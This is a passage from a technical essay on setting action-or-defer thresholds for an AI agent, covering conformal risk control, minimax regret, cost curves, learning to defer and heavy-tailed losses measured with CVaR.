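A result of ten errors would pass under the first two procedures and fail under the others. Selection with guaranteed risk narrowly fails, with an upper bound of about 1.02%. In fixed-sequence testing, a very strict threshold may accept too few cases. With these settings, the agent needs at least 230 accepted cases without an error to show that the rate is below 1%. If the first threshold in the sequence accepts fewer than that, the procedure stops immediately.

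### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, use a simpler calculation to control the average loss. The designer gives each calibration case a loss that depends on the threshold, then chooses the loosest threshold at which

n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here n is the number of calibration cases, R is their average loss and B is the largest possible loss. If a wrong action has a loss of 1 and everything else has a loss of 0, the condition becomes (errors + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case will be an error. With 2,000 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the designer can accept up to 19 wrong actions.

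This works because, if the 2,000 calibration cases were shuffled together with the next one, any of the 2,001 would be equally likely to come last. If the designer could use all of them to choose a threshold that kept their average loss at or below α, the expected loss on the last case would equal that average. The designer sees only 2,000 and assumes the worst about the other one, so the chosen threshold is at least as strict. The expected loss therefore stays at or below α, provided that a stricter threshold never increases the loss.

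Wrong actions meet this condition because a stricter threshold can turn a wrong action into a deferral but can't create a new wrong action. Conformal risk control therefore applies directly to the wrong-action rate, but not to selective risk, which can rise when a stricter threshold removes correct actions and leaves the errors in place. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some losses that don't meet the condition, the expected loss can be almost as high as the maximum, whatever the target.

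Later work relaxes the condition, but its guarantees are weaker or depend on other assumptions. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, consider a loss that can rise or fall as the threshold changes. They show that with m candidate thresholds and n calibration cases, the expected loss exceeds the target by at most something on the order of √(log m/n). For 100 thresholds and 10,000 calibration cases, their bound on the excess is 1.8 percentage points, which is too much for a designer who wants an error rate of 1%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead relies on stability, which means roughly that adding one case should have little effect on the outcome of the calibration. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) deals with errors among accepted answers, but its guarantee becomes exact only as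 the calibration set grows without limit.

### On average, or with probability 1 − δ

Conformal risk control bounds the average error rate over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. Suppose 100 companies calibrate the same agent to a 1% target, each with its own sample. The guarantee would hold if half of them had a true rate of 0.5% and half had 1.5%. With Learn then Test and a δ of 10%, about 90 or more of the companies should have a true rate of 1% or less, though the rest could be well above it. An insurer covering all 100 companies might be satisfied with the average, but a company with one agent and one calibration set has more reason to want the Learn then Test guarantee.

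Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that a limit on the average error rate guarantees only a much looser limit for a single company. If the average is at most α, the probability that the company's true rate reaches α/δ is at most δ. With α at 1% and δ at 10%, the company can be 90% confident only that its rate is below 10%.

The stronger guarantee usually makes the agent defer more often. With n calibration cases, the safety margin in conformal risk control shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while margins based on standard confidence bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n. If the agent acted on all 2,000 calibration cases, selective risk would equal the wrong-action rate. Conformal risk control would then allow up to 19 errors, and the exact binomial test only 13.

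### Language models that abstain

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to an early version of Google's Gemini Pro. For each question, the model generated its most likely answer and ten more answers with some randomness. It then estimated how many of the ten agreed with the first, and answered only if the number was high enough. The method relies on models' tendency to contradict themselves when they are unsure, so it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

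The researchers tested the method on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when somebody could have visited a place, with a target error rate of 10% and 3,200 calibration questions. With agreement between answers as the score, the model answered 8.2% of all test questions wrongly and abstained on 11.7%. With the probability that the model gave to its own wording as the score, it answered 8.4% wrongly but abstained on 21.9%. Agreement was therefore a much better guide to which puzzles the model could solve. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores performed about equally well.

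With both scores, the share of all questions answered wrongly met the target. The selective risk, which is the error rate among only the questions the model answered, was about 9.3% for the first score and 10.8% for the second, so the second would have missed a 10% target for selective risk.

The guarantee also depends on how well the designer can identify errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 answers to the puzzles by hand and found that a standard word-matching score graded 45 of them wrongly. They switched to asking the model itself whether two answers matched, which produced 4 mistakes after they adjusted the cut-off. They calculated that the true error rate could still be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. One of their targets was 5%, so a model that appeared to meet it could have a true error rate of 10% because of grading errors alone.

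Generating ten extra answers to every question takes a lot of computation. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) presents a method, Tail-CRC, that needs only one answer per question. It first trains a model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. It then takes the 10% of tokens (short pieces of text) in the model's written answer to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, and averages their surprisal, which is higher for less probable tokens. The model submits its answer only if this average is below a threshold set by conformal risk control.

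Chen and Li tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 300 Omni-MATH problems, with a target of wrong submissions on at most 6.5% of all problems. With the shorter of two length limits, calibration reduced wrong submissions from 30.3% of all problems to 5.8%, and correct submissions from 29.3% to 16.7%. The error rate among submitted answers fell from about 51% to 26%. An operator could therefore truthfully report that the model had met its target, even though a user would find about a quarter of its answers wrong.

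The guarantee holds on average, so the error rate in a single test can exceed the target. Chen and Li's measured rate of wrong submissions met the target in 28 of 36 combinations of model, limit and target. When they repeatedly divided the problems into new calibration and test sets, the rate for the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 6.31% on Omni-MATH and 6.41% on another set, DAPO, just below the 6.5% target. The calibration problems also had to resemble the test problems. With thresholds calibrated on DAPO, a smaller model gave wrong answers to 9.8% of the Omni-MATH problems under the shorter limit and 12.8% under the longer one.

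Chen and Li also used Learn then Test to try to certify the error rate among submitted answers. They tested 72 combinations of model, length limit and target on each set of problems. They could certify 49 on DAPO but only 3 on Omni-MATH, all at a target of 30%. A weak model has to abstain often to reach a low selective risk, and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a formula for the minimum abstention rate. Frequent abstention leaves fewer answers to test. In the Omni-MATH example above, the model submitted answers to only about 67 of 300 problems, and 17 or 18 of them were wrong. That sample is too small to rule out a true error rate above 30%.

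## The case for a threshold that holds up across a range of costs

A designer who sets a target error rate doesn't have to estimate the cost of an error, but also makes no use of what they do know about costs. The owner of the errand agent may not know the exact cost of a wrongly deleted file, yet be sure that avoiding the mistake is worth at least 5 questions and at most 100. The designer can use several methods to set a threshold from such a range.

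### When the averages are enough

A Bayesian would reply that the owner should assign probabilities to the possible costs and use the average error cost, E[e], and the average deferral cost, E[d]. If the size of the error cost is independent of whether the agent errs, Chow's rule works with these averages in place of known costs, so the agent should act when r(x) is below E[d]/E[e]. The spread around the averages does not affect the expected loss.

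Suppose a question counts as a loss of 1 unit and an error is equally likely to count as a loss of 5 or 100. The average loss from an error is 52.5, so the threshold is about 1.9%. On day one, the agent takes only the 600 actions with a 0.5% risk, for an expected loss of 557.5 units. Averaging the thresholds for the two possible losses, 20% and 1%, would instead give a threshold of 10.5%, which would let the 10% group through and raise the expected loss to 995.

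The independence condition matters too. Suppose half the files in the 2% group would cost $5 to restore and the other half $100, and the agent can't tell them apart. If errors are equally common in both halves, deleting a file has an expected loss of $1.05. If all the errors fall on the $100 files, it is $2, and if they all fall on the $5 files, it is 10 cents. The owner needs the average cost of the errors that the agent actually makes. (For a heavy-tailed cost, there may be no finite average to use.)

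It's also unclear where the probabilities should come from. Drummond and Holte's *Cost Curves* (2005) describes a proposal by Adams and Hand, who argue that experts in a field can often give a rough probability distribution over the possible costs. But a rough distribution may not settle whether the agent should act or defer. If every cost from 5 to 100 is equally likely, the average is 52.5 and the agent defers the 2% group. If the cost is instead equally likely to fall in any range that spans a doubling, such as 5 to 10 or 50 to 100, the average is about 32. The threshold then rises to about 3.2%, and the agent acts on the 2% group. Few owners could say which distribution better describes their uncertainty.

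### Worst-case cost and minimax regret

Planners of power stations and flood defences have the same difficulty. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give the example of hydrogen heating in Britain, which may or may not become common by 2040. They see no reasonable way to assign probabilities to the outcomes. Planners in this position often use rules that need only a list of scenarios.

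The simplest of these rules minimises the worst-case cost. Any agent that ever acts loses more as the cost of an error rises, so the worst case is always the highest error cost in the range. For the errand agent, the rule is therefore the same as Chow's rule with an error cost of 100, and the rest of the range doesn't affect the threshold.

Minimax regret uses both ends of the cost range. A rule's regret at a given cost is its loss minus the loss of the best rule at that cost. The designer finds each rule's largest regret over the range and picks the rule with the smallest one. The table shows the calculation for day one.

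| The agent acts on | Loss at a price of 5 | Loss at a price of 100 | Regret at 5 | Regret at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 300 |
| the 0.5% group | 415 | 700 | 275 | 0 |
| the 0.5% and 2% groups | 190 | 950 | 50 | 250 |
| all but the 40% group | 140 | 1,850 | 0 | 1,150 |
| everything | 190 | 3,800 | 50 | 3,100 |

The agent should act only on the 0.5% group if the aim is to minimise worst-case loss, because this gives the smallest loss, 700, when the error penalty is 100. Acting on the 2% group as well is slightly better under minimax regret, because it lowers the maximum regret from 275 to 250.

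Anderson and Zachary explain why planners might prefer to minimise maximum regret rather than worst-case cost. Suppose every option does badly in one disaster scenario. A planner who minimises worst-case cost will choose whichever option is slightly less bad in the disaster, even if it is much worse in every other scenario. Regret gives weight to the scenarios in which the choice makes a difference. Anderson and Zachary also compared the rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost between 0 and 1. Minimising maximum regret gave an average cost of 0.329, compared with 0.343 for minimising worst-case cost, a fairly small advantage. Minimising expected regret would lead to the same choice as minimising expected cost, because the cost of the best option in each scenario doesn't depend on the planner's choice.

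The errand agent can reduce its maximum regret further by acting on only some of the files in the 2% group. If it acts on each one with a probability of about 58%, its expected regret is about 145 at both ends of the range. But two files with the same risk may then be treated differently by chance, which an owner may find hard to accept.

### Why only the ends need checking

The designer doesn't have to try every price between 5 and 100. For any fixed rule, the expected loss is the number of deferrals plus the expected errors times the price, which is a straight line when plotted against the price. Acting on the first two groups, for example, gives 150 + 8 × price. The lowest possible loss at each price is on the lowest line at that point, and Drummond and Holte call the curve these points form the lower envelope. As the price rises, the envelope moves to lines with fewer expected errors,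 so it gets flatter.

Regret is the gap between a straight line and this envelope. The gap can shrink to zero and then grow again, but it can't peak in the middle of the range, so its largest value is at one end. For example, acting on the first two groups has no regret at any error cost from 10 to 50, but a regret of 50 at an error cost of 5 and 250 at an error cost of 100. If the deferral cost also has a range, the same argument applies to both costs together, and the designer checks the four combinations of their extreme values.

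### Who sets the top of the range

However, the answer depends entirely on the ends of the range. If the top were 200 instead of 100, acting on the first two groups would have a regret of 750 at the top, while the maximum regret for acting on the 0.5% group alone would still be 275. Minimax regret without randomising would then defer the 2% group. Any top above 105 changes the choice. With a top above about 487, the agent defers everything, which an owner could cause by choosing 500 just to be safe.

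The bottom of the range has less influence than the top. Raising it from 5 to 7 would also make the agent defer the 2% group, but lowering it has a limited effect. Even if errors cost nothing, an agent that acts only on the 0.5% group has a regret of just 400, because it asks 400 unnecessary questions. Regret at the top has no such limit, so once the top is above 130, an agent using minimax regret won't accept the whole 2% group, whatever the bottom is. Randomising makes the change gradual, but the result still depends on the top. With a top of 200, the agent would act on about 28% of the 2% group instead of 58%.

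Whoever sets the top of the range therefore largely sets the threshold. If a trading platform and its customer disagree about the cost of a bad trade, the higher estimate will largely determine the threshold, even if the range includes both. Anderson and Zachary criticize minimax rules in general on similar grounds. They argue that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up choosing a few scenarios just as arbitrarily.

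As a compromise, they suggest that the planner give partial information about the probabilities, for example that an extreme scenario is less likely than a central one. Suppose the owner considers only prices of 5 and 200, and says that 200 has at most one chance in four. The expected regret of acting on the first two groups is then at most 225 (three quarters of 50 plus a quarter of 750). That is below 275, so the agent acts on the 2% group again. This seems a reasonable use of limited knowledge, but the owner now has to justify the one-in-four limit.

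### The list of options matters too

Minimax regret also depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose the software doesn't offer the setting that defers only the 40% group. At a price of 5, the lowest possible loss rises from 140 to 190. Acting on the 0.5% group alone then has a maximum regret of 225, and acting on the first two groups still has 250, so the agent defers the 2% group. If the vendor adds the missing setting, the agent acts on the 2% group, even though the new setting has a maximum regret of 1,150 and is never selected.

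This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding an option should not change the choice among the others. Anderson and Zachary warn that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this weakness. A vendor who wanted an agent to interrupt less could exploit it too, by adding a reckless setting to the options being compared. The designer can largely prevent this by always comparing every possible threshold.

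Chow's rule needs only the ratio e/d, but the choice that minimizes maximum regret also depends on which of the two costs is uncertain. So far a question has cost 1 unit and the cost of an error has varied. If the owner instead knows that an error costs $20, but a question could cost anything from 20 cents to $4, an error still costs 5 to 100 times as much as a question. Acting on the 0.5% group alone now has a maximum regret of $1,100, because the agent might ask 400 questions at $4 each. Acting on the first two groups has a maximum regret of $200, and this remains the best choice even if the ratio could reach 200.

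Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, raise a related objection to work by Liu and Zhou, who fixed the cost of one kind of error at 1 and gave the other a range. Rescaling each set of costs this way doesn't change the best rule for that set, but it makes total losses under different sets impossible to compare.

Wang and Tang study cases where several experts disagree about costs, and minimise the largest total cost under any expert's figures. If one expert's costs are at least as high as everyone else's for both kinds of error, the problem reduces to using that expert's figures, much as the errand agent used the top price. The interesting case is when one expert thinks wrongly deleting a file is worse and another thinks wrongly keeping it is. Wang and Tang prove, under mild assumptions, that the best compromise among any number of experts is either the best rule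 for one of them or the best compromise between two. This makes the calculation manageable, but also means the other experts' figures may have no effect on the result.

### Comparing classifiers before the costs are known

A range of costs can be very useful when the same choice is best throughout it. On day one, acting on the first two groups is best at any cost from 10 to 50, so people who put the cost at 12 and 45 should make the same choice. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, by Provost and Fawcett, presents a method for finding such ranges when choosing among classifiers with two labels, such as fraudulent and legitimate accounts.

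An ROC curve shows how many of the positive cases a classifier catches for each share of the negative cases that it wrongly flags. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. If the designer plots several classifiers and stretches a string over the top of their curves, the string traces the convex hull. A classifier whose curve doesn't touch the hull can't be the best choice under any combination of costs and class frequencies, so the designer can discard it.

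The costs determine which part of the hull is best. The relevant slope is the cost of a false alarm times the number of negatives, divided by the cost of a missed positive times the number of positives. In one of Provost and Fawcett's examples, negatives outnumber positives by five to one, a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a missed positive costs $200 to $250. The slope then ranges from 0.2 (5 × 10/250) to 0.5 (5 × 20/200). A single classifier is best throughout this range, and only its threshold needs fine-tuning. In a second example, the slope ranges from 0.5 to 3 and each of three classifiers is best for part of the range, so the designer needs better information about the costs.

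Provost and Fawcett then propose a hybrid that stores every classifier on the hull and switches between them when the costs become known. If the false alarm rate is limited, the best point may lie between two stored classifiers, and the hybrid reaches it by tossing a weighted coin to choose between them for each case. The hybrid does at least as well as the best available classifier under any costs, but only if somebody supplies the costs when the system runs. This postpones the choice of threshold, which helps if the costs will be clearer later but not if people will still be disputing them.

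Drummond and Holte's cost curves present the same information in a form that is easier to read. The horizontal axis combines the error costs with the frequency of each class, and the vertical axis shows the expected cost, scaled so that a classifier that gets everything wrong has a cost of 1. Each classifier with a fixed threshold is a straight line. The graph shows where a classifier is worse than giving every case the same label. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced an earlier experiment on sonar data that tested cost ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. At the last two ratios, none of the decision trees beat giving every case the same label.

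These methods cover classifiers that always answer. *On Abstaining Classifiers* (Friedel, 2005), a master's thesis in bioinformatics, extends cost curves to abstention. Friedel notes that many factors contribute to a cost and that people may rate each one differently. The thesis therefore plots the lowest achievable expected cost against two ratios, the cost of a false positive and the cost of abstaining, each divided by the cost of a false negative. The result is a surface instead of a curve. A companion chart shows which classifier is best at each combination of ratios. People who disagree about the costs can look up their own ratios on this chart and see whether they would choose different classifiers. If they would, Friedel's charts show how much the choice matters, but people still have to make it themselves.

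### Capping the number of deferrals

In the bounded-abstention model, the owner can set the cap on deferrals to the number of cases people have time to check. On day one, an owner who can check 150 cases would have the agent defer the two riskiest groups, whatever the cost of an error. The owner probably knows this capacity much better than the cost of an error.

Pietraszek tested the model on 15 datasets with four caps and three ratios between the two error costs. In 179 of the 180 combinations, the abstaining classifier had a significantly lower error cost than the best classifier without abstention. However, this comparison averaged the cost over only the cases each classifier decided, so deferring a hard case removed it from the average without penalty. A second set of 180 tests counted a cost for every deferral, and the abstaining classifier still had a significantly lower cost in 152.

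A single cap does not control which kind of case the agent defers. Guan and colleagues propose BA2, a method with a separate cap for each class. It searches inwards from both ends of the ROC curve until the share of each class between the two thresholds is within its cap.

Guan and colleagues compared BA2 with Pietraszek's model on four datasets: German credit, hepatitis, cmc and abalone. The share of positives ranged from 8% in abalone to 30% in German credit. In the first comparison, they gave both types of error the same cost and set every cap at the same level. With caps of 30%, the two models differed most on abalone.

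| Abalone, caps of 30% | Single cap | BA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases rejected | 73% | 28% |
| Negative cases rejected | 27% | 29% |
| Sensitivity | 26% | 83% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Sensitivity here is the share of positives that the classifier identified correctly, out of those it decided. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a classifier separates the classes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The single cap kept total rejections near 30%, but the classifier rejected almost three quarters of the rare class and missed most of the rest. This would matter to an owner whose positives were signed contracts.

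BA2 did not perform best on every measure when Guan and colleagues treated errors on positives as more serious. With rejection caps of 10% for positives and 30% for negatives, its sensitivity on German credit was 99%, compared with 83% or 84% for the single-cap model, but the area under its ROC curve was 0.69, compared with 0.73 to 0.76. On cmc, BA2 slightly exceeded its caps, rejecting 21% of the positives against a cap of 20% and 34% of the negatives against a cap of 30%.

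Guan and colleagues also tested whether BA2 could keep total costs low without using the cost values. For each test, they generated 1,000 random sets of costs and compared BA2 with a method that minimised the total cost directly. When the rejection cost was fixed at 1 unit, BA2 had the lower total in 591 to 782 of the 1,000 sets, depending on the dataset and the range of error costs. When the rejection cost varied too, BA2 had the lower total in 403 to 452 sets and the higher total in 112 to 161. The remaining sets were ties or cases where rejection was not worthwhile.

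Although BA2 itself doesn't use costs, Guan and colleagues took its caps from the average rejection rates of the competing method, which did. The experiment therefore shows that BA2 finds good thresholds when somebody supplies sensible caps, but not that a designer who knows nothing about the costs could choose those caps. The caps still reflect a judgement about how bad each mistake is.

*MOBA* (Guan, 2019) postpones part of that judgement. Within the caps, the method looks for pairs of thresholds for which no other pair has a lower error rate on one class without a higher rate on the other. The designer then picks from the whole set according to the costs, if they are known, or another measure such as accuracy. The designer sees the trade-offs before choosing, but must still set the two caps at the start.

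### Unknown deferral costs

Recent work on learning to defer, where a system learns when to pass a case to a person or another model, mostly treats the cost of asking as known. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), for example, the system is given each expert's consultation fee and consults one when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. The paper defines regret as the shortfall from the best policy on the same sequence of cases with the same fees, so a policy with small regret can still perform poorly if those fees are wrong.

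The fee for consulting an expert can greatly affect how often a system asks for advice. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) varied the fee while keeping the forecasting data and the experts the same. The system consulted an expert in every round when advice was free, in 75% of rounds at a fee of 0.4, in 40% at 1.6, in 14% at 3.2 and in none at 6.4. A designer who knew only that the fee was between 0.4 and 3.2 could therefore justify consulting an expert in anywhere from 14% to 75% of rounds.

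Choosing a training method may be easier than choosing how often to ask for advice. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) compares training methods at a range of advice fees, and on two tasks one method had the lowest average loss at every fee tested. A designer could choose that method without knowing the exact fee, as long as the fee was within the tested range, but the system would still need the fee to decide when to ask for advice.

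*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) drops the assumption that cost information is freely available during training. Its system has to query the experts' costs within a budget. The errand agent could similarly time the owner's replies for a week before setting a threshold. This could narrow the range of costs considerably if they are stable.

These costs may not be stable within a single task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that deferral can recover the most before an agent commits to an irreversible action, and may recover less as side effects accumulate. But waiting can also give the agent better evidence about whether it needs help. If the errand agent asks before it starts deleting files, the owner can still save all of them. Asking halfway through takes the same minute of the owner's attention but can save only the files that are left.

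## The case for limiting the worst losses when costs are heavy-tailed

A designer who works from a range of costs has to know the highest possible cost, and for some errors nobody knows it. An agent that tidies files might delete a draft that takes five minutes to restore, or it might delete the only copy of the customer database. The worst loss in the owner's records is a poor guide to how bad the next one could be.

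Neither main rule handles heavy-tailed costs well. The error-rate rule counts a typo in a file name and a wiped database as one error each, unless the designer sets a separate limit for severe errors. Chow's rule reflects the difference in severity only through the average cost of an error, which depends mostly on a few extreme losses.

### When the average depends on losses nobody has seen

Suppose a question costs 1 unit, every error costs at least 1, and the chance that an error costs more than *x* is 1/*x*ᵃ. This is a Pareto distribution with tail index *a*, and a lower index means a heavier tail. With an index of 1.2, about 6% of errors cost more than 10 units and about 0.4% cost more than 100. The average cost of an error is *a*/(*a* − 1) if *a* is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

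| Tail index | Median cost of an error | Average cost | Threshold under Chow's rule | Share of the average from the worst 1% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 | 16.7% | 46% |
| 1.05 | 1.9 | 21 | 4.8% | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | infinite | the agent never acts | – |

A typical error costs about the same in all three rows, but the thresholds differ widely. On day one, the errand agent would take the actions with a 10% risk at an index of 1.2 but defer them at 1.05. If the index were 1 or lower, it would defer everything, including the 600 actions with a 0.5% risk.

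The owner can't easily find the right row by averaging past losses. At an index of 1.2, half of the average comes from the worst one in 64 errors. At 1.05, half comes from the worst one in about two million, so an owner who averages the costs of 1,000 past errors will usually get a figure well below the true average of 21. Estimating the index works better, because its standard error is roughly a/√n for n recorded errors. If the costs followed a Pareto law exactly, about 250 errors would be enough to distinguish 1.2 from 1.05. But the owner would still be assuming that the law holds for losses far larger than any in the records.

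### Two replies: caps and costly deferrals

An obvious reply is that no real loss is infinite. A company can't lose more than it has, so the designer can cap the cost of an error and calculate the average cost with that cap. The table shows the threshold Chow's rule then gives.

| Tail index | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 1,000,000 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 21.1% | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 1.05 | 14.6% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
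| 1 | 12.6% | 6.7% | never acts |
| 0.8 | 6.3% | 1.3% | never acts |

With a cap on losses, Chow's rule always gives a usable threshold. The size of the cap has little effect on the threshold at a tail index of 1.2, but at 0.8, raising the cap from a thousand to a million cuts the threshold to about a fifth of its value.

A cap on losses is much easier to defend when it reflects what the agent has access to. The trading bot that sent a stranger about $250,000 could have lost at most $500 if its builder had put only $500 in its wallet. An owner can also limit losses with payment limits and tested backups, and then apply Chow's rule without having to guess the maximum loss.

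Another reply is that losses from deferral can be heavy-tailed too, whereas the conclusion that the agent should never act assumes that asking is safe. If a question has to wait because the owner is on a plane, the company may miss a loan payment, and the lender may demand the whole loan back. Suppose one deferral in 200 leads to a loss from the same Pareto law as an error, and the others cost 1 unit. If M is the average cost of an error under some cap, a deferral costs 0.995 + 0.005M on average. Dividing by M gives a threshold of 0.5% + 0.995/M. The threshold stays above 0.5% however high the cap is, so the agent always takes the 600 safest actions.

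### The dismal theorem

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem. If a catastrophe could drive future consumption towards zero, and people have to learn the size of the risk from limited observations, then the amount of consumption they should give up today to secure one more unit in the future has no finite expected value.

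The proof depends on uncertainty about the spread of possible outcomes. Suppose economic growth follows a normal distribution, which has thin tails, but nobody knows its standard deviation. A Bayesian estimates the standard deviation from past observations and averages over the values that remain plausible. The result is a Student-t distribution, which is close to the normal in the middle but has much heavier tails. As disasters get larger, their probability falls more slowly than the harm from them grows, so the expected harm is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected harm remains infinite for any finite number of them.

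The same calculation applies to the errand agent. An owner might reasonably assume that the logarithm of an error's cost is normally distributed. The average cost is then finite if they know the standard deviation, but infinite if they start with no firm view of it and have to estimate it from a record of past errors.

Weitzman anticipated the reply about caps and used one himself. He set a floor under consumption, based on how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. One illustrative value for that amount put the floor at 1% of current consumption, and a value ten times as high put it at about 0.1%. The floor removes the infinity, but the answer then depends heavily on its level, which nobody knows how to set. He made an exception for cases where firm prior knowledge limits the total damage, for example because the risk affects only a small part of what somebody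 owns. An errand agent with a $500 wallet fits that exception much better than an agent that administers all of a company's servers.

He also asked how the heavy tail of climate damage compares with the heavy tails of proposed remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and said he did not know the full answer. These remedies are analogous to an agent's deferral when deferring is itself costly.

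The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he worked through a version with a Pareto distribution, where the expected value is infinite only if people's risk aversion is high relative to the tail index. With an index of 3, the standard coefficient of risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

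He then estimated the index from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimate was about 4.2 for falls of more than roughly 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that the tail was not heavy enough for the theorem to apply, though he still wanted analysts to watch for cases where it does.

Nordhaus also objected to the way the theorem values disaster. Under its assumptions, a society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance of a collision. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues develop this objection and derive the conditions a measure of welfare must meet to keep a cost-benefit analysis from depending too heavily on the assumed distribution.

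His most useful point for an abstaining agent is that the theorem does not consider the choice between policies. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they make no difference to which policy is best. Similarly, an extreme loss counts against acting only if deferring would make it less likely. If the owner approves every deletion without looking, asking about the dangerous ones interrupts the owner without preventing any losses.

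The dispute leaves the tail index as an empirical question, which is harder for an agent's owner to answer than it was for Nordhaus. He had 6,543 overlapping ten-year periods, and his estimate still fell by almost half when he looked only at the largest disasters. Few companies have records of their agents' errors that extend nearly as far into the tail.

### Value at risk and CVaR

A designer can limit the worst losses directly instead of relying on the average. Two measures from finance are useful for this. The 99% value at risk is the smallest loss that outcomes exceed at most 1% of the time. The 99% conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 1% of outcomes.

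For a Pareto distribution with tail index a, the 99% value at risk is 100 raised to the power 1/a, and the CVaR is a/(a − 1) times as large. At a tail index of 1.2, the worst 1% of errors each cost more than about 46 units and average about 278. At 1.05, the two figures are about 80 and 1,690. Lowering the index from 1.2 to 1.05 multiplies the average cost of an error by 3.5 and the CVaR by about 6.

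These figures cover only errors. To assess an action, the designer also has to count the outcomes in which nothing goes wrong. The table includes those outcomes for the four groups on day one.

| Chance of error | Expected loss, index 1.2 | 99% value at risk, index 1.2 | 99% CVaR, index 1.2 | 99% CVaR, index 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.03 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 1.8 | 11 | 41 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 6.8 | 41 | 188 |
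| 40% | 2.4 | 22 | 130 | 705 |
| Asking instead | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the owner accepts only actions with a CVaR of at most 20 units. At a tail index of 1.2, the agent takes the 0.5% and 2% groups and defers the 10% group, which Chow's rule would accept because its expected loss is below 1. At 1.05, the tail is heavier and the limit makes the agent more cautious, as the owner presumably wants, so it takes only the 0.5% group.

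But the owner had to choose both the limit of 20 and the level of 99%, and neither is easier to justify than a cost. The owner also can't avoid the choice by having the agent minimise CVaR case by case. Even the safest actions have a CVaR of 3, compared with 1 for asking, so the agent would defer everything.

If the tail index is 1 or lower, the average loss is infinite, and so is CVaR, the average loss in the worst 1% of errors. The value at risk is still finite because it depends only on where the worst 1% begins. For an index of 1, it is 100 units.

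### What a quantile leaves out

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent should act if it aims for the best value at risk. The model produces a prediction set, a list of possible outcomes that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The agent finds the worst result each action could have across the outcomes in the set, then takes the action whose worst result is least bad.

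They prove that an agent that knows only the prediction set can't guarantee more by any other rule, provided α is below 50%. With a suitably designed set, it also does as well as an agent that knows the full probabilities. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, pairs this with the corresponding result for agents that minimize average loss, which need the probabilities themselves. An agent using Chow's rule therefore needs calibrated probabilities, while one that aims for the best value at risk needs only a well-chosen set. Simeone treats abstention as one more action. The designer can assign it a fixed cost or use the outcome of the decision made by the person who takes over.

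Kiyani and colleagues also give a method for building the sets from a calibration set and any existing model. For each new case, the agent states a result that it expects to achieve or exceed. The method guarantees that the agent falls short in at most a share α of cases, but it doesn't limit the size of the shortfall. Like conformal risk control, the method assumes that every order of the cases is equally likely.

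In the earlier example of the signed contract, a file has a 0.5% chance of being a contract that would cost $5,000 to replace, and asking costs $1. With α at 1%, the prediction set can leave the contract out, since "draft" alone is right 99.5% of the time. Within that set, deleting the file costs nothing and asking costs $1, so the agent deletes it, and would do so however much the contract was worth. Under Chow's rule, the agent compares the $25 expected loss from deleting with the $1 cost of asking, and asks. It also asks if it uses CVaR, by a wider margin, because the contract accounts for half of the worst 1% of outcomes and the CVaR of deleting is therefore $2,500.

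A smaller α would put the contract back in the set, but an even rarer disaster could still fall outside it. The guarantee is also an average over cases, and by design the method protects some cases more than others wherever this improves the average result the agent can promise. Kiyani and colleagues note that a designer can demand the guarantee separately for particular groups of cases, so an owner could require it for contracts alone.

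### Controlling CVaR with data

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced conformal risk control to limit an average loss, and left open whether it could limit CVaR. In *Conformal Risk Training*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) show that it can, using a formula that turns CVaR into an average. For any cut-off t, the formula averages the amount by which each loss exceeds t, counting losses below t as zero. It then divides that average by 0.01 and adds t. The smallest result over all values of t is the 99% CVaR, so a designer who keeps the result for one fixed t below the limit also keeps the CVaR below it.

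With n calibration cases and a largest possible loss of B, the designer chooses the loosest threshold at which

t + 100 × (total excess over t + B − t)/(n + 1) ≤ the CVaR limit.

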